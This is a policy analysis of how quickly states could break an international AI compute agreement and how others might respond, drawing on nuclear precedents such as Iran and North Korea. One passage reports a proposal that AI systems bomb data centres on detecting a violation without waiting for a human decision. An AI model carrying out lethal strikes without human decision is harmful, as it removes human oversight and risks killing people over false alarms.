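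How quickly a state could attack depends on where its forces are. A neighbour with missiles ready could strike within hours of an order. A distant state might need a week or two to move ships and aircraft and get permission to fly over other countries.

The attacker would also have to disable most of the site. If a strike destroyed 800,000 of the site's million chips, the remaining 200,000 could still do the whole reference run in about 73 days. To push that beyond 145 days, the attacker would have to destroy more than 900,000. Hitting the substation would turn everything off at once, but the chips would be undamaged and the host might be able to repair the substation.

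None of this helps much against a host with nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo notes that many American data centres are in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, and that Chinese missiles aimed at them could easily start a world war. A small host can't threaten that kind of escalation itself, but an ally might do so on its behalf. If that ally had also supplied the engineers and the training code, other states would in effect be confronting the ally.

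| Response | Time to affect the chips once ordered | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic demand | Days, or never | The host has to give in |
| Economic sanctions | Months to years | The host already has its chips |
| Withdrawing staff and accounts | Hours to weeks | The host may have trained replacements |
| Withholding the chips' codes | Minutes to weeks | Most chips in use today don't need codes |
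| Sabotage prepared in advance | Hours to days | The host can repair the damage |
| Sabotage begun after the seizure | Months | The run may finish first |
| Military attack | Hours to two weeks | A nuclear-armed host may retaliate |

### The response margins

The next table shows the response margin (breakout time minus response time) in days for five situations, counting a month as 30 days. In each low case the violator is quick and other states are slow, and each high case is the reverse. An owner-host is a nuclear-armed state, such as the United States or China, whose own companies run the chips on its territory. Times for seizures start on the day of the seizure.

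| Violator | Case | Assembly + training | Detection + decision + action | Response margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-host with inspectors | Low | 10 + 15 = 25 | 15 + 30 + 60 = 105 | −80 |
| | High | 30 + 29 = 59 | 1 + 5 + 4 = 10 | +49 |
| Small host of pooled chips | Low | 10 + 15 = 25 | 15 + 14 + 14 = 43 | −18 |
| | High | 60 + 58 = 118 | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 | +111 |
| Non-host under consolidation | Low | 360 + 360 = 720 | 810 + 30 + 30 = 870 | −150 |
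| | High | 3,240 + 360 = 3,600 | 720 + 30 + 30 = 780 | +2,820 |
| Rich state with few chips, compute dispersed | Low | 30 + 132 = 162 | 180 + 30 + 30 = 240 | −78 |
| | High | 1,260 + 132 = 1,392 | 120 + 30 + 30 = 180 | +1,212 |
| United States, compute dispersed | Low | 10 + 15 = 25 | 60 + 30 + 60 = 150 | −125 |
| | High | 30 + 29 = 59 | 20 + 5 + 4 = 29 | +30 |

The training times follow from the number of chips and these assumptions:

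- The United States and both kinds of host use a million H100-equivalents. They achieve 40 per cent utilization in the low case and 20 per cent in the high case.
- In its high case, the small host also spends as much compute on experiments as on the final run.
- The non-host has 40,000 hidden H100-equivalents, which take it one to nine years to collect.
- The rich state uses 110,000 H100-equivalents. It rents them in the low case, and in the high case it builds a data centre at Germany's typical pace.
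- All the response times are invented. Against nuclear-armed states, "action" means sabotage or withheld codes. Against the small host, it means a military attack.

The margin can be positive or negative in all five situations, so the table doesn't show whether other states would stop the run in time. Against an owner-host in the low case, recognizing the seizure on day 1 instead of day 15 would only raise the margin from −80 to −66 days, so other states would also have to decide and act much faster, probably with sabotage or codes prepared before the seizure. Against a small host, the same earlier detection would raise the margin from −18 to −4 days, and also deciding five days sooner would make it positive.

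With a non-host, by contrast, other states may notice the run too late to stop it. In the low case, the non-host finishes on day 720 and other states don't notice until day 810, so acting faster wouldn't help them. If they notice in time, they probably have months or years to respond.

The size of a negative margin matters less than the size of a positive one, because once a violator has the model, it makes little difference whether other states were one month late or five. The non-host's low case (−150 days) is therefore not really worse than the rich state's (−78 days). Consolidation should also make the non-host's low case less likely, because the state would first have to hide 40,000 H100-equivalents from inspectors. For the United States, inspectors improve the margin by 45 days in the low case and 19 days in the high case, entirely because of the assumption that other states would recognize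 a violation sooner.

The deadline for stopping the run may also come before it ends, because a host could copy the partly trained model to another site each day. If an attack destroyed the main data centre when the run was 90 per cent complete, a host with 100,000 hidden chips could finish in another 14.5 days.

### Answering with one's own run

A government that can't stop the violator may resume its own training instead. Suppose the United States and China each have a million H100-equivalents under national consolidation, and one of them starts a forbidden run. The other recognizes the violation after one day, takes five days to decide, and then needs the same 25 days as the violator to train. The violator finishes six days earlier but has no advantage in chips. A government that expected so small a gain might decide not to start the run.

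Matching wouldn't stop the forbidden run, though, and the world would end up with two forbidden models. Matching may be enough for a government that mainly fears domination by its rival, but MIRI, which fears superintelligence whoever builds it, would consider the agreement to have failed.

National stockpiles are also very unequal. If each country used its whole stockpile, and Epoch AI's shares of 72 per cent for the United States and 10 per cent for China are right, a run that took the United States 14.5 days would take China about 104. The United States could therefore easily match a Chinese breakout, but China would struggle to match an American one. Plan A, the agreement in *AI 2040*, would narrow the gap. Forethought gives its 2040 shares as 35 per cent for the United States, 20 per cent for China and 45 per cent for everyone else, so a run that took the United States 14.5 days would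 take China about 25. This would make a breakout less tempting for Washington, but it would also make the agreement itself less attractive. Forethought worries that China would be in a much stronger position to win a race if the agreement broke down.

If states pool all their chips in a single stockpile, the contributors have none left to match the violator's. The next table shows who would have working chips after a breakout if the world had two million H100-equivalents and nobody had hidden any.

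| What happens | Violator's chips | Other major power's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Two national stockpiles: the other state resumes training | 1 million | 1 million |
| Two national stockpiles: the violator destroys the other state's chips | 1 million | 0 |
| Two national stockpiles: each state destroys the other's chips | 0 | 0 |
| One pooled stockpile: the host seizes it | 2 million | 0 |
| One pooled stockpile: the contributors destroy it | 0 | 0 |

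If the host seized a pooled stockpile, the states that contributed chips could fairly credibly threaten to bomb the data centre. They would already have lost the use of their chips, so they would lose little more by bombing it than the hope of getting the chips back by negotiation. A state that still had its own working data centres would have more to lose, because the host could retaliate against those data centres.

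### Deterrence by threatened destruction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the AI powers already deter one another, in a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, if one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would have a reason to sabotage the project, because they would fear that the state would either dominate them or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Since sabotage is relatively easy, a state that expects to be sabotaged has little to gain from trying to build superintelligence.

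Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to keep this deterrence from leading to war. States could build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allow inspections, so that nobody would attack on a mistaken suspicion. They could also agree on jointly controlled off-switches. Consolidation would fit well with all of these measures. But deterrence also depends on sabotage working within the few weeks that a host with a million chips would need, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't estimate whether it could.

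*AI 2040* proposes making the threat part of the agreement, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. In addition to the codes, each side would build its new data centres within the other's reach, the Americans in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada. If the agreement broke down, each country could send troops to take over the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy their own chips before enemy troops could capture them. Both countries would lose a great deal of money, but neither would have to bomb the other's homeland.

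The scheme covers new data centres because they would speed up a race the most. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country a year away from superintelligence in 2029. By 2033 it might be only a month away, partly because it would have so many more chips. Destroying those chips would give everyone else back some of the lost time.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Forethought's most serious objection to mutually assured compute destruction is that fear of retaliation, which deters states from launching a nuclear attack, could here deter them from punishing a violator. If the United States broke the agreement, China would have to destroy the American data centres knowing that it would probably lose its own, so it might prefer to keep its data centres and race.

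Carrying out the threat could even worsen China's position. Under Plan A, countries keep some chips in storage where the other side can't destroy them, in roughly the same proportions as before the agreement. Forethought calculates that China would have about half as much computing power as the United States before the destruction and a tenth as much afterwards. Before losing the data centres, the United States could also have copied out its model and new algorithms.

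Destroying the data centres would not be enough either. Forethought argues that the victim would also have to destroy the violator's chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. Citizens and companies on both sides would object strongly. Forethought estimates that by 2040 the extra chips could shorten an intelligence explosion from a year to a single day, so if leaders took several days to decide, the violator might finish first.

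When the interviewer put a similar objection to Kokotajlo, he replied that the threat is supposed to be expensive to carry out. If destroying data centres were cheap, governments might threaten it in every trade dispute. He expects a state to do it only to prevent something it fears more, such as a rival's superintelligence, and to use tariffs and ordinary diplomacy for lesser violations. He concedes that the United States might call other countries' bluff by claiming that it could now build superintelligence safely. They might doubt this, but not enough to wreck their own economies. He still thinks that this world would be safer than the present one, because people would have had several more years to study the risks.

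His reply is reasonable for a danger that everyone recognizes, but weaker for an ambiguous one. A government would hardly sacrifice its own data centres over a reference run the size of Grok 4's, even if the agreement banned it, so a violator could break the limit in small steps. Kokotajlo says he worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario posted on the forum GreaterWrong, objects that the plan has no decision procedures. Without a rule for what counts as a serious violation, governments would have to argue about it during the few weeks or days they had to respond.

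Forethought suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. That would cut decision time to almost nothing, but the systems would have to be far more accurate than the automatic checks in the earlier illustration, which produced about 365 false alarms for each real one.

The threat also becomes harder to organize with more than two powers. If Europe had large data centres too, Forethought expects that some would have to be within China's reach and others within America's. Neither country alone could then destroy all of Europe's computing power, and if Europe and China broke the agreement together, the United States could not stop them.

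### Who gains from moving first

If each side can quickly destroy the other's data centres, each has a reason to strike first. Friedman argues that vulnerable data centres could invite pre-emptive attacks, seizures or hasty destruction after a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because some weapons, such as missiles on submarines, would survive a first strike, so a government can wait until it's sure it is under attack. Data centres wouldn't survive, and Friedman says their owners would face "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure.

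Forethought describes how a violator might exploit this. It would first undermine the monitoring and start its project in secret, copying the model and new algorithms to a safe place as it went. It would also prepare to defend its own data centres and destroy its rival's as soon as the rival found out. In the table above, this would leave the violator with a million chips and the rival with none, a far bigger gain than the six-day lead it would have if the rival resumed training. Forethought suggests making such a plan harder by banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres, but this would leave the data centres open to attack by others.

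Governments that feared a breakout would also be tempted to act too soon. They would have only 25 days, and checking the evidence would use up time they needed to respond. In the earlier illustration, an alarm that the host couldn't explain had only about a 22 per cent chance of being real, so a government that attacked at that point would hit an innocent host nearly four times out of five.

Switching chips off remotely would be a better response to uncertain evidence than bombing them, because the other side could switch them back on if the alarm proved false. A host that expected a temporary shutdown would also have less reason to rush into a run than one that expected missiles. Kokotajlo recommends having both the shutdown codes and the exposed locations, in case one fails. If governments tried the codes first and they worked, they could investigate for weeks while the chips were off.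 They would need to consider an attack only if the chips kept running.

Friedman's criticism of Plan A implies that the countries hosting the data centres would have their own reasons to act. Asked whether Canada and Mongolia would accept the data centres, Kokotajlo replies that if they refused, negotiators could find other countries that wanted the investment and influence. He regards the location as a major concession to the host, which would be physically able to destroy the data centres and could ask for a share of them or the right to see what they were being used for.

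That influence could make a host a useful guarantor of the agreement, but also a threat. Mongolia could promise to shut down the American data centres if Washington broke the rules, or threaten to destroy them unless Washington gave it money or political support. It couldn't easily use them for its own training run while the chips needed codes from China. But if China supplied the codes and the engineers, the two countries could take over America's new data centres together, and American forces would have to cross Chinese or Russian territory to reach them.

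## What do nuclear facilities show about seizure by a host state?

Nuclear history suggests that other states would notice a seizure almost at once but might still fail to stop it. When North Korea expelled international inspectors in December 2002, other governments knew within days. About six months later, by its own account, North Korea had finished reprocessing fuel that held enough plutonium for several bombs. Since 1946, planners have tried to ensure that a state seizing a nuclear plant would need a long time to make weapons with it. Two of the best-known plans aimed for about a year, whereas a host that seized a million running AI chips might need only 25 days.

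### The plan of 1946

At the start of 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government wanted to propose a system of international control to the United Nations. A group of consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, drew one up in the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report after the diplomat Dean Acheson and the group's chairman, David Lilienthal.

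The consultants thought inspection would fail if states kept running their own dangerous plants. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material. States would keep safer activities, such as small research reactors. Cheating would be easier to spot because any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority would be illegal, whatever its purpose. The MIRI draft would make undeclared clusters of chips easier to spot for the same reason, but it would not make cheating inside declared data centres easier to spot.

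The Authority's plants would still have to be in some country. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted that the Authority couldn't defend them against the host's army and that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. It proposed that the charter spread plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one nation seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs. The dangerous plants would go where security required, even if another country needed their electricity more.

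The consultants also wanted to make each plant less useful to a host that seized it. The Authority would keep stocks small and, where possible, "denature" them by mixing in a form of the same element that makes a bomb hard to build. The consultants estimated that a host would then need a year or more after a seizure to produce enough weapons to influence a war. The seizure would be an "instantaneous dramatic danger signal", so other nations would have most of that time to prepare.

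That year depended on the state having to build new plants. In a Department of State press release of April 1946, scientists from the wartime bomb project estimated that a state would need one to three years to build plants for removing the denaturant and to process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If the plants already existed, the delay might shrink to months. A host might have such a plant if it seized the Authority's own separation plant along with the stockpile. Similarly, slow connections between groups of AI chips would delay a host much less if it had faster cables and switches ready.

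If each country consolidated its own AI chips, they would only partly follow the 1946 plan, because the American stockpile would be about seven times China's, according to Epoch AI's figures. Pooling all the chips in one country would do the opposite of what the consultants recommended.

Moving to a balance of plants would also be risky. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that the existing plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, leaving it in a favourable position if the plan broke down. This gave the Soviet Union good reason to worry. It rejected a revised version, the Baruch Plan, and tested its own bomb in 1949, so nobody ever tried the balance of plants.

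*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) applies these concerns to AI. It argues that designers of a verification agreement must compare breakout time with response time, ensure that major powers wouldn't be worse off if the agreement collapsed, and find a workable path to it from the present. An agreement that moved American chips to China over several years could fail the last two requirements even if the final balance would have been stable.

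### How the Iran deal bought a year

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear explosion, while a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas. In the 2015 deal between Iran and six other powers, breakout time meant the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It didn't include building the bomb. The calculation resembles the one for a training run:

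breakout time = enrichment work ÷ (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units. Most of the work goes into the early stages, so enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent, the highest level the deal allowed, takes nearly three-quarters of the work needed for a bomb. The negotiators therefore limited both the centrifuges and the stock of enriched uranium. The table uses the standard enrichment formula and assumes that each of Iran's centrifuges produces 0.9 units a year. For simplicity, it treats all the earlier stock as enriched to 3.67 per cent.

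| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | about 10,000 | 5,060 |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | several tonnes | about 200 kg |
| Work needed for one bomb | about 1,460 units | about 4,420 units |
| Breakout time | about 2 months | about 12 months |

These rough results match American officials' estimate at the time that the deal would lengthen breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. If Iran had kept its stock of low-enriched uranium, halving the number of centrifuges would have lengthened breakout time only to about four months. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of this uranium to Russia in December 2015. It kept many of its surplus centrifuges in storage at Natanz, its main enrichment site, under monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The other powers could accept this because reinstalling the centrifuges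 would take time and inspectors would see it.

American officials wanted a one-year breakout time so that they could detect a breakout and respond with sanctions or, if necessary, force. The deal's procedures could have used up 89 days of that year. Iran could argue for up to 24 days about letting inspectors into a suspicious site, and restoring United Nations sanctions could take another 65. That would have left about nine months for the sanctions to work or for governments to try something else. A host that seized a million running chips could finish its training run one day after a 24-day dispute over access ended.

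Iran shortened its breakout time gradually and never attempted a sudden breakout under the deal. The United States withdrew in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the limits one by one in 2019, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which takes about 99 per cent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. By 2024, American officials put the breakout time at one or two weeks. Inspectors had reported much of this as it happened, but no single step led other states to attack the enrichment plants openly. A state hosting AI chips might shorten its breakout time in the same way, for instance by getting permission for faster networks and larger halls before it broke the main rule.

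### What inspectors lost after the strikes

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Before the attacks, the IAEA had inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the main enrichment plants and stopped the inspections. According to the Persian text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the agency suspended its work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety.

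Some inspections resumed at undamaged sites that autumn, but a second war began in February 2026. Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal to end it in June. Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reported that month that they were starting talks on a permanent settlement. In September, the IAEA's governing board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By November, the talks with the United States had produced no new limits on Iran's nuclear work.

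The IAEA reported on 13 November that it still couldn't verify the state or location of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* cites a warning from the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The agency can't rule out that Iran has diverted the uranium, but doesn't claim that it has. The agency is also looking for an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

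An attack on a large data centre could have a similar result. If it destroyed most of the chips but led the host to expel all inspectors, other states might lose track of the surviving chips and of every other declared site in the country. The attack would then have delayed the first run but made a second one harder to find.

The threat of attack can also make a state less willing to accept inspectors. Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. On 29 November, its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued that the IAEA couldn't demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) also reports his claim that Iran built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats. A compute agreement that relies on both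 inspectors and exposed data centres would have to persuade hosts that the inspectors weren't choosing targets.

### Matching inspections to breakout time

The IAEA bases the frequency of its checks partly on how quickly a state could turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb, which it calls the conversion time. Its estimates assume that the state has already built and tested the necessary facilities in secret. The agency then sets a timeliness goal, which is how soon it wants to detect the diversion of enough material for one bomb.

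| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Even if these goals are met, a state might finish the metal parts before inspectors notice anything missing. If it starts with pure metal, it could finish them about three weeks before the deadline for detection. It would still have to assemble the bomb, but other governments would have little or no time to stop it.

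A compute inspectorate could instead start with the breakout time and subtract the time governments need to decide and act. The next table uses an invented figure of 20 days for deciding and acting. It assumes the worst case, in which the violation begins just after a visit and goes undetected until the next one.

| Violation | Breakout time | Longest safe gap between checks |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a million running chips | 25 days | 5 days |
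| Use of a million chips switched off in place | 45 days | 25 days |
| Secret use of 100,000 running chips | 145 days | 125 days |
| Use of a million stored chips, with no data centre ready | 380 days | 360 days |

Inspectors would therefore need to check chips in use almost constantly, while a yearly visit might be enough for chips in storage if other states also watched for a new data centre. If governments needed 30 days to decide and act, no inspection schedule would protect them against the first violation. The host would have to keep fewer chips running, or run them under limits that it couldn't quickly remove.

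An inspection schedule also works only while the host lets inspectors in. Iran's uranium at 60 per cent counts as highly enriched, so the goal for it is one month, but by November 2026 the IAEA had been unable to verify it for about 17 months. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies the underlying weakness as the agency's lack of power to compel a sovereign state. The IAEA can only report the problem to governments that might do so.

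### North Korea's withdrawal

Other states learned of North Korea's actions almost at once. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea had frozen its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, and the IAEA was monitoring some 8,000 used fuel rods there. The agreement broke down in late 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. On 22 December, North Korea began removing the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras. The last inspectors left on 31 December, and ten days later North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons.

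The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council 43 days after the inspectors left. The Council discussed it on day 99 and took no action. By about the end of June, North Korea claimed to have reprocessed all the rods. Six-nation talks began in August 2003 but didn't stop the programme, and North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions over the country's nuclear programme only after that test.

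*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents North Korea as an example of weak enforcement against powerful actors. But in 2003 North Korea was poor and had never tested a bomb. Its protection came from artillery that could hit Seoul, China's opposition to sanctions, and US preparations to invade Iraq. A small country hosting AI chips could be almost as hard to stop as a great power if it had similar protection. If the response were as slow as in 2003, a host with a million chips running would finish its run before the IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council.

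Governments sometimes move faster. Israel struck Iran one day after the IAEA's board found Iran in violation of its obligations, because it had prepared the attack long before. A government can respond very fast when it has already decided what it is willing to do and has its forces ready. Governments might also react more urgently to a forbidden AI run that they believed could produce superintelligence than they did to North Korea, which in 2003 was years from a usable arsenal.

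### Enrichment plants with several owners

The nearest nuclear equivalent to pooled compute is an enrichment plant jointly owned by several countries. An expert group appointed by the IAEA's head studied such arrangements in a 2005 report, INFCIRC/640. The group thought that staff from several countries would make secret diversion harder, but warned that the host might expel the foreign staff, leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and run the plant alone.

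Urenco, owned by British, Dutch and German interests, has enrichment plants in all three countries, so no partner depends entirely on another's territory. Eurodif enriched uranium in France and gave its foreign partners a share of the product, but did not teach them how to make it. Iran invested in Eurodif in the 1970s, but after its 1979 revolution it never received its share of the uranium. Iranian officials have since used this to argue that their country needs its own enrichment plants. A state that sent its chips to a foreign data centre would face the same risk, because the host could stop it from using them even if the host never started a forbidden run itself.

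*Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements* proposed a multinational company that would run Iran's enrichment plants inside Iran. Foreign partners would share ownership and management, and Iran would give up enrichment outside the company. Supporters argued that Iran was going to enrich uranium anyway and that foreign staff on site would see more than visiting inspectors. Critics feared that Iran would seize the plant once it was running, or that Iranian staff would learn enough to build a secret one. The second fear had a precedent from the 1970s, when the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from Urenco's Dutch operations.

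The larger an enrichment plant is, the greater the fear that its host will seize it. Fuelling one large power reactor takes roughly 100,000 separative work units a year. A host that seized a plant with that capacity could in theory make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about 20 days from natural uranium, or in five from uranium already enriched to 3.67 per cent. Rearranging the centrifuges would take extra time. A plant built for an ordinary civilian purpose would therefore give its host about as short a breakout time as a million AI chips would.

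Governments never adopted the Forden-Thomson plan. In 2025, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional enrichment consortium but disagreed over whether it could enrich uranium on Iranian soil. The proposal to share ownership did not settle who would control the plant in a crisis.

### Where the comparison breaks down

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for comparing AI training with uranium enrichment, since both need an input that is difficult to produce and take place in large facilities that outsiders can detect. For breakout time, however, chips resemble centrifuges more than uranium, because they do the processing and can be reused. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium might be enough for ten bombs, and making more would require more uranium. A stockpile of chips limits only how fast a state can train. A million H100-equivalents could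 complete the reference run about 25 times a year until they wore out.

Chips have one advantage over uranium for inspectors, which is that they have a short life, while uranium hidden today will still be usable in a century. But chips are harder to catch in transit than uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that they aren't radioactive, so border guards can't find them with radiation detectors.

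The finished products differ even more. If other states responded late to North Korea, they could still hope to limit it to a few bombs, since each new one needed more plutonium. A state that has trained a forbidden model can copy it within hours and send it anywhere. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, notes that the release of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls based on hardware. Other states also can't remove a dangerous model the way they removed most of Iran's enriched uranium in 2015, by shipping it to Russia, because a government could hand over one copy of the weights and keep another.

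Enrichment is also far more predictable than AI development. Analysts argued about how well Iran's centrifuges worked, but the amount of work needed for a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium depends on physics and doesn't change from year to year. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure how far a sample has been enriched. They can count chips too, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* is right that they have no comparable measurement of what an AI system can do. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, and better algorithms could reduce the amount. A breakout time of one year for AI, or the two or three years some people propose, would therefore be much harder to calculate than Iran's and could shrink without anyone breaking the agreement.

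## How do stockpile size, better algorithms and existing models change the answer?

Better algorithms and existing models would shorten breakout time much more for non-host states than for hosts. A host that seizes a million running AI chips could already finish the reference run of 5e26 FLOP in about 25 days, and better algorithms wouldn't shorten the 10 days it spends taking control of the site. A non-host state first has to collect chips, and better algorithms would shorten both the collecting and the training. Destroying chips would slow both kinds of state, but governments would have to destroy nearly all the chips to slow a large host by much.

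### Keep the chips or destroy them?

Scher and colleagues accept that keeping existing chips may make breakout too quick for other states to stop, whereas scrapping the chips and the industry behind them might put it a decade or more away. They present keeping the chips, and with them today's AI, as a compromise between what would work and what governments might accept. Keeping the chips also gives governments a reason to join that they wouldn't have if the agreement destroyed every chip. Under the draft, members may own and make AI chips under supervision, while a non-member that did so could face action from members.

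Governments could destroy some chips and keep the rest, but halving a stockpile only doubles the training time. If the United States holds 72 per cent of an extrapolated world total of 50 million H100-equivalents, it has about 36 million. After destroying 97 per cent of them, it would still have about a million, enough to finish the reference run in two weeks. For the run to take a year, it could keep only about 40,000, or 0.1 per cent of the original stockpile.

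A limit on the size of each site might be easier to accept. But if each site could hold at most 40,000 H100-equivalents, the world's 50 million would need about 1,250 sites, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 nuclear facilities. A host could also link several small sites for one run, so the limit would achieve little unless inspectors controlled the connections between sites too. The MIRI draft instead lets the inspectorate demand that a country use fewer sites.

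Some of the stockpile could be left to wear out, because AI chips last only about three to five years. The draft would let its Executive Council cap yearly chip production so that owners could replace old chips but not build up a surplus. Scher and colleagues also consider banning all new chips as a fallback in case inspectors can't monitor the factories. Within about five years, such a ban would have much the same effect as destroying chips, but no government would have to scrap working hardware. It would also shrink hidden stockpiles.

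Destroying the declared chips would make any hidden ones more valuable. If investigators missed 1 per cent of 50 million H100-equivalents and one government held all the missed chips, it could finish the reference run in 29 days, and no other state could respond by resuming its own training. The estimate of a decade therefore depends on an almost complete count of the world's chips.

### How fast algorithms improve

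Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls each year. Barnett reports published estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. The low estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

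The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several levels of ability, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least computation. A weighted average of the slopes is a 60-fold reduction per year in the computation needed, and the median is 16-fold.

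Other estimates fall between these two or below them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used another statistical model. Anson Ho, who worked on both statistical studies, gives his own judgement in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Gundlach gives the lowest figure in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holding the model's size and data fixed.

| Source | Central estimate, per year | Published range |
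|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | – |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2 to 50 times |
| Epoch AI (Ho's judgement) | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |
| MIRI (its author's expectation for the next year) | 20 times | 2 to 200 times |

The ranges are wide partly because developers rarely publish how much computation they used, and a few unusual models can distort a trend. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the training compute. That pace would compound to an implausible 244-million-fold improvement over a year. Still, the reference run is based on Grok 4, so a state that could copy OpenAI's methods might match Grok 4 with about 1e26 FLOP, which a million chips could perform in three days.

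Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates progress, and some use better algorithms and data than others at any given time. Ho reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that ignoring these differences could make one of Ho's estimates as much as nine times too high. But according to the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, several ability levels still show gains of 16 to 26 times a year without the suspected outliers. Catch-up progress is the relevant kind for a violator trying to reproduce an existing model. Around 10 times a year seems a reasonable middle guess, but 3 is quite possible.

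### Do small projects benefit as much?

Most of these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it needed. At small scale, their experiments, combined with figures from other studies, could explain less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated 22,000-fold.

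They attribute most of the difference to changes that help more as training runs get larger. The biggest was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Epoch AI reads their results as showing that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in a run of 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had tested for such an effect and found it negligible.

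Gundlach and colleagues experimented with runs of at most about 1e18 FLOP and extrapolated to 1e23. A hidden run of 5e24 FLOP would be large by comparison and would probably get most of the benefit of better algorithms, so inspectors probably can't count on small hidden projects missing out. The results matter more for what happens after an agreement. If much past progress came from making runs bigger, a ban on big runs should slow further progress.

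### The reference run in two years

The next table shows how much computation it would take to train a model as capable as Grok 4 after two more years of progress. Rahman assumes the 1.5-fold rate for software under the MIRI draft. The last column shows how many H100-equivalents could finish the run in a year. All the times assume 40 per cent utilization.

| Progress per year | FLOP needed in two years | Time with a million chips | Chips needed to finish in a year |
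|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5e26 | 14.5 days | 40,000 |
| 1.5 times | 2.2e26 | 6.4 days | 18,000 |
| 3 times | 5.6e25 | 1.6 days | 4,400 |
| 10 times | 5e24 | 3.5 hours | 400 |
| 60 times | 1.4e23 | 6 minutes | 11 |

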